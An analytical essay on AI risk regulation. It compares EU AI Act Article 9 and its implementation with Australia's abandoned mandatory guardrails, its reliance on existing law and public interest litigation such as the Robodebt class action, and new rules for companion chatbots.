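The final text meets the authors' main concern by dropping "as far as possible". It also calls for "appropriate and targeted" precautions and an "appropriate balance" in carrying them out, which leaves room for proportionality. But the negotiators removed the word "reasonably" from the judgement of acceptability, along with the weighing of benefits and the role for outsiders. Those omissions matter because the authors had warned that "technically feasible" was practicable only if the Parliament's other wording softened it. A separate model for each hospital, for example, is technically feasible but would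 cost €30 million a year. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which could supply part of what the authors wanted on legitimacy.

A clause that the negotiators took from the Council limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. On a literal reading, a risk that nobody can reasonably reduce falls outside the Article, so the provider never has to judge whether it is acceptable. That reading would defeat the paper's point that some systems are too dangerous to sell however well the provider manages them. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and a court may well avoid it.

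Later scholars disagree about how far the Act lets providers weigh costs and benefits. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as a form of ALARP, so that providers must reduce risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. If that is right, the Act implicitly adopts the compromise suggested in 2023. But the words "reasonably practicable" do not appear in Article 9, and the work that Teichmann cites for this step is about investment risk, so the reading is better seen as a proposal for how to interpret the Act. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. On rights, Teichmann accepts that the Act sets no numerical thresholds and looks to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and case law for guidance. That would give providers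 a firmer limit than ALARP does, at least where the courts have already ruled on a similar interference.

Courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because the duties do not yet apply. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

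- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as education, employment and migration;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI within products that EU product safety law already covers.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9. But the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the Commission to limit how the Article applies to some products where other EU law protects people at least as well. If the Commission did this for medical devices, their makers could again be held to the "as far as possible" standard, this time with the qualification about benefit and risk.

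The European standards bodies are writing the standard that providers will probably use to show compliance. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no acceptable levels itself. An annex offers only guidance on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that technical committees would decide how much risk to people's rights was tolerable, but this committee has left that decision to providers, who have a financial interest in it.

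Outsiders have had some chance to comment on the procedure for setting criteria, but not on the criteria that any particular company will choose. In Germany, for example, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a public enquiry on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. If the standard is published then, the developer of the admissions software will have about eight months to apply it and decide how many unfair rejections it considers acceptable.

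## Should Australia rely on new AI rules or on lawsuits under existing law?

Australia has no equivalent of Article 9. A company that sells admissions software there must obey privacy, discrimination and consumer law, but no general AI statute requires it to look for risks before selling the software. The government proposed duties of that kind in September 2024 and dropped them in December 2025. Fraser wanted Parliament to enact them, and he also studies what injured people can do without them. These interests are connected because rules to prevent harm achieve little unless someone can enforce them, and lawsuits tend to fail when companies have kept no records.

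### Rules need consequences

In August 2023, ADM+S researchers responded to a government discussion paper with Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues' *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023). Fraser was one of 27 contributing authors. The lead author, Kimberlee Weatherall, warned readers not to assume that every contributor agreed with every comment, so Fraser may not agree with all of its arguments. The same caution applies to the 2024 Senate submission, which APO's *Kimberlee Weatherall* describes as also a collaboration led by Weatherall.

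The group gave "qualified support" to risk-based regulation, which requires firms to find and reduce risks before they release a system and imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses. AI can harm many people quickly, and courts usually step in only afterwards. The qualification was that a firm must expect consequences if it ignores a risk and someone gets hurt. That requires a law against the harm and a credible threat of enforcement.

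Weatherall and colleagues doubted that Australia had enough of either. The EU was adding its AI Act to strong data protection law and other routes to a remedy, whereas in Australia the group found several gaps:

- Australia has no federal charter of human rights. Only Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have their own.
- People who complain of discrimination or a breach of privacy generally have to go to a regulator first. These regulators are short of resources and mostly mediate, which may satisfy one complainant but sets no precedent and can leave a faulty system running.
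- When a system does a little harm to a great many people, a regulator may reject each complaint as too small.
- An AI system may pass its tests and then produce one harmful output that the victim can never reproduce.

Parliament has since narrowed the second gap by letting individuals sue over serious invasions of privacy.

The group thought governments should generally regulate what people do, whatever technology they use, and it did not want Australia to copy the EU's law. Rules that apply only to AI give firms a reason to argue that their software is not AI, and the group saw signs of this under a New South Wales government scheme for assessing AI projects. It also referred to a separate submission on testing and certification by Fraser and a smaller group of ADM+S researchers. Australia lacks the network of standards and certifiers on which the EU relies, and Fraser's group thought it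 unclear whether even the EU's network would suit AI.

### What happened to the guardrails

At first the government moved towards regulation. In its interim response of January 2024 it drew on the 2023 submission for a diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's life, as Campbell (2024) reports in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*. That September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. They included risk management, data governance, testing and record-keeping. The department set out three ways to make them law:

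1. amend existing laws one field at a time;
2. pass a framework law with common definitions, and amend existing laws to match;
3. pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

Several of Fraser's ADM+S colleagues argued for the single Act in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), though Fraser is not a listed author. They also wanted a central AI body and detailed binding rules that the government could update without new legislation. Their position is slightly at odds with the 2023 group's warning about regulating a technology, but the two groups only partly overlap.

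By mid-2025 Fraser judged that momentum "seems to have stalled". Ed Husic, the minister who had pushed for the guardrails, had moved to the backbench, and the Trump administration was pressing allies to regulate American technology companies less. On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, confirming that it would not introduce the guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal". According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, the government promised instead to build on "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". It also promised a A$30 million AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI.

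In March 2026 the institute was still recruiting, and the government had scrapped its plan for an expert advisory body. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, described the result as "wait and see", except for promised rules on automated decisions by government. They counted at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies just on government use of AI.

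Their main complaint was about predictability, which the government also says it values. Australia abandoned the guardrails around the time Donald Trump returned to office, so they asked whether a new American president in 2029 would change Australian policy again. The timing suggests that American pressure played a part, but does not show that it was decisive. The government's own agencies had also advised against AI-specific law.

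### The case for existing law

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, supplied much of that advice. In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it objected to comparing AI with a world free of risk. It said a self-driving car should be compared with a competent human driver, and a diagnostic tool in a remote town may have to be compared with having no specialist at all.

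The Commission wanted governments to ask first whether existing law deals with a risk, then whether they could clarify or amend that law, and to write a new rule only if its benefits exceed its costs. For general-purpose models, it preferred to wait for real harms to appear. It ruled out a single AI Act because it expected regulators' roles to overlap and people to argue for years over what the Act meant.

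The Productivity Commission later called for the government to pause the guardrails, Startup Daily reported. In its final report on data and digital technology, the Commission (2025) described AI-specific rules as a "last resort". It estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's economic output over a decade. That estimate is a reason to avoid clumsy regulation, but it does not measure how much of the gain the guardrails would have prevented.

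The Commission and the 2023 ADM+S group both prefer rules that apply whatever the technology, and want better-funded regulators. They differ over who should bear the risk in the meantime. The Commission suggests that negligence and consumer law may be adequate where a harm is reversible and money can make up for it. That is reasonable for a refund error, but not for a suicide. Even apparently reversible harms can do lasting damage. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of a person who loses a welfare payment, cannot pay the rent and is homeless by the time the payment resumes.

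In October 2025, the Australian Treasury similarly found that consumer law, together with other legislation, was "broadly capable of adapting" to AI. The responsible minister promised to consult the states on "a handful of minor changes", according to Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025).

The finding depends partly on what courts and ministers might do in future. Some respondents to the review worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm. The Australian Treasury replied that the rules on safety defects might cover psychological harm, and that a minister might be able to recall a product that caused it. But no court had yet applied those rules to psychological harm, and nobody had ordered a recall on that ground. Ministers can also set mandatory safety standards, but only for consumer goods and a few related services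 such as installation and repair, so the standards probably could not cover a chatbot that counts as a service.

The review considered whether courts should presume causation in some AI cases, as the European Commission had once proposed. The Treasury found "insufficient evidence" that Australia needed this, but it also said that detailed consideration of the burden of proof was outside the review's scope. It expected the government's continuing work on safe and responsible AI to look at remedies under other laws. Two months later the government dropped the guardrails, which had been central to that work. The review is therefore good evidence that consumer law doesn't need rewriting for AI, but much weaker evidence that Australia could do without the guardrails.

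Bello y Villarino and Fraser point out that Australia has almost no test cases on AI in negligence, administrative law, discrimination law or consumer law. This lack of cases weakens the government's confidence in existing law, but also makes it hard for critics to prove that existing law has failed.

### Retrofitting

In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) asked how lawyers could use public interest litigation against harmful automated decisions. These lawsuits aim to change practice or protect a group as well as compensate a claimant. They interviewed twenty people, including barristers, solicitors, policy advisers, academics and consumer advocates, for about an hour each. They found interviewees through their own contacts and those people's suggestions, then sorted the answers into themes.

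This is a good way to collect tactics from experienced people, but it cannot show how often the tactics work. The sample grew out of the researchers' own networks, so it probably over-represents people who already want more accountability. Companies and agencies that defend such cases might have described the same lawsuits differently.

Their main example of what litigation can do is Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients it had supposedly overpaid. The calculations spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, so people with irregular work often appeared to owe money when they did not. Tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee all failed to stop the scheme. Fraser and Stardust credit the threat of liability in a class action with ending it. They say the government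 agreed in the settlement to repay more than $751 million and withdraw more than $1 billion in debt notices.

An individual's lawsuit also mattered. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that a debt it had calculated from averaged income was invalid. Robodebt is strong evidence that lawsuits can succeed where complaints and inquiries have not. But the class action ended in a settlement and set no binding precedent. The software was also decades-old technology and, as the 2023 ADM+S group stressed, "definitely not AI", so a law confined to AI would not have covered the scheme. A lawyer could explain the error in a sentence, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

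The word "retrofitting" comes from Min Guo, a barrister who acted for the claimants in the class action. He uses it to mean applying old legal claims to problems that judges or Parliament did not have in mind when they created those claims. For example, when the government took phones from people in immigration detention, one litigator had no human right to rely on, so he argued from property law.

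Fraser and Stardust do not define the three types in their title, and several interviewees fit more than one. Retrofitters look for old claims that they can extend to new harms. The barrister Michael Rivette spent 14 years helping to extend breach of confidence, a claim about the misuse of private information, until it covered "mere distress". That could help a chatbot user whose secrets a company has misused, because in negligence the user would need a recognised psychiatric illness.

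Pragmatists choose clients and claims that courts and funders will accept. Several interviewees liked negligence because plaintiffs can win damages without proving what the defendant intended, and because the law has adapted to new technology before. They were less optimistic about discrimination law, where awards are small and which was designed to deal with bigoted people. One litigator found it easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist, even when prejudice was behind the negligence. Rivette also adds untested arguments to a conventional claim if they won't hurt the client, so that a private dispute may produce new law.

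For activists, a lawsuit is one part of a campaign, and even a defeat can help. Lizzie O'Shea, a solicitor, described a Melbourne abortion clinic that sued the local council for failing to stop people harassing patients outside. The clinic lost, which showed that the council had no duty to act, and campaigners used the result to press for safe access zones.

The interviewees were frank about the obstacles, and they suggested ways to reduce some of them:

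| Obstacle | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| People do not know that software helped decide their case, or how | Notice, documentation and logs, and systems that researchers and journalists can inspect |
| Small harms are scattered among many people and several regulators | A better way to collect and compare complaints, networks for referring cases and perhaps a specialist digital legal centre |
| A claimant who loses may have to pay the other side's legal costs; in a class action, the lead claimant bears this risk alone | Advance limits on costs, as in the UK, or a rule that only the government can have to pay the other side's costs when someone sues it in the public interest |
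| A lawsuit can take over a claimant's life | Better-funded community organisations that support claimants |

None of these would stop a defendant from settling a promising case before a judge can rule on it. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, saw this tactic as one reason effective litigation over Robodebt took so long. Other interviewees objected to relying on lawsuits at all, because they come after the harm and usually produce only incremental change.

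Fraser and Stardust largely accept this. They call litigation a last resort and say the government should implement the guardrails "as a matter of urgency". They also quote Weatherall's point that such regulation would create a "paper trail" for enforcing other laws, which is probably the best argument for having both new rules and lawsuits. Ruth would still have to sue over her mower, but if the guardrails had covered it, the maker would have had to test it and keep the results. In a 2022 paper, Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock distinguished three levels of access to an AI system: reading its documentation and logs, running queries on it, and examining it as its developer would. Record-keeping duties would help with the first, and a court could then decide whether a claimant needed more.

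### Companion chatbots

Governments have been quicker to act on companion chatbots. Fraser (2024) raised the issue in *Deaths linked to chatbots* in October 2024, after the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The guardrails were still under consideration at the time, and they would have applied only to systems that met the definition of high risk. A definition based on fields such as education and employment could easily miss a product that people use for company.

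Australia, California and New York have since introduced enforceable rules, as Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*. Australia's rules are industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registered under the *Online Safety Act* in September 2025. Since March 2026 the codes have required services, including companion chatbots, to keep children away from sexually explicit material and material that encourages self-harm, in some cases by checking users' ages. The Commissioner enforces the codes, but they give injured users no right to compensation. California's statute, SB 243, lets injured users sue the operator, which is one answer to the ADM+S group's question, "or what?"

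Fraser and colleagues subtitled their paper *From Locks and Blocks to Relational Accountability*. Age checks and content filters are examples of locks and blocks. They may protect a child from a violent persona, but they do little for an adult whose chatbot encourages dependence without breaking any content rule. In that case the danger comes from how the company designed the relationship. *Locating fault for AI harms* makes a similar point in discussing marketing and personas.

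Regulating people's relationships with companion chatbots is harder than regulating content, partly because some people value these products. ADM+S describes one user who found encouragement in an AI friend when human company was unavailable, and also reports Fraser's warning about the dangers. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* proposes a dedicated theory of harm, based on how firms make money from intimacy and may exploit it. That would cover more than negligence does, but lawmakers would have to decide when ordinary attachment becomes an injury.

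Parliament could impose a duty of care on companies by statute rather than wait for judges to recognise one. In the 2023 ADM+S submission, Weatherall and colleagues asked whether such duties might suit the various firms in the AI value chain. They thought it arguable that neither negligence nor consumer law imposed a duty on the developer of a foundation model. In a footnote, they sketched a possible law under which people could recover damages if they were harmed after a firm failed to assess or reduce a risk properly. A court would presume that the failure had caused the harm unless the firm proved otherwise.

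These are the group's suggestions, and they do not establish that Fraser himself proposed a statutory duty. In his 2025 article, Fraser wrote of expanding "existing duties of care", which judges can do case by case. In November 2024 the government announced its own version, a Digital Duty of Care, which the Australian Treasury describes as an obligation on digital platforms to keep Australians safe and prevent online harms. Its value to chatbot users would depend on who could enforce it and whether Parliament covered companion apps and the developers of the models behind them. If only a regulator could enforce it, a bereaved family would have no claim under it, even with clear proof that a company had broken the law.
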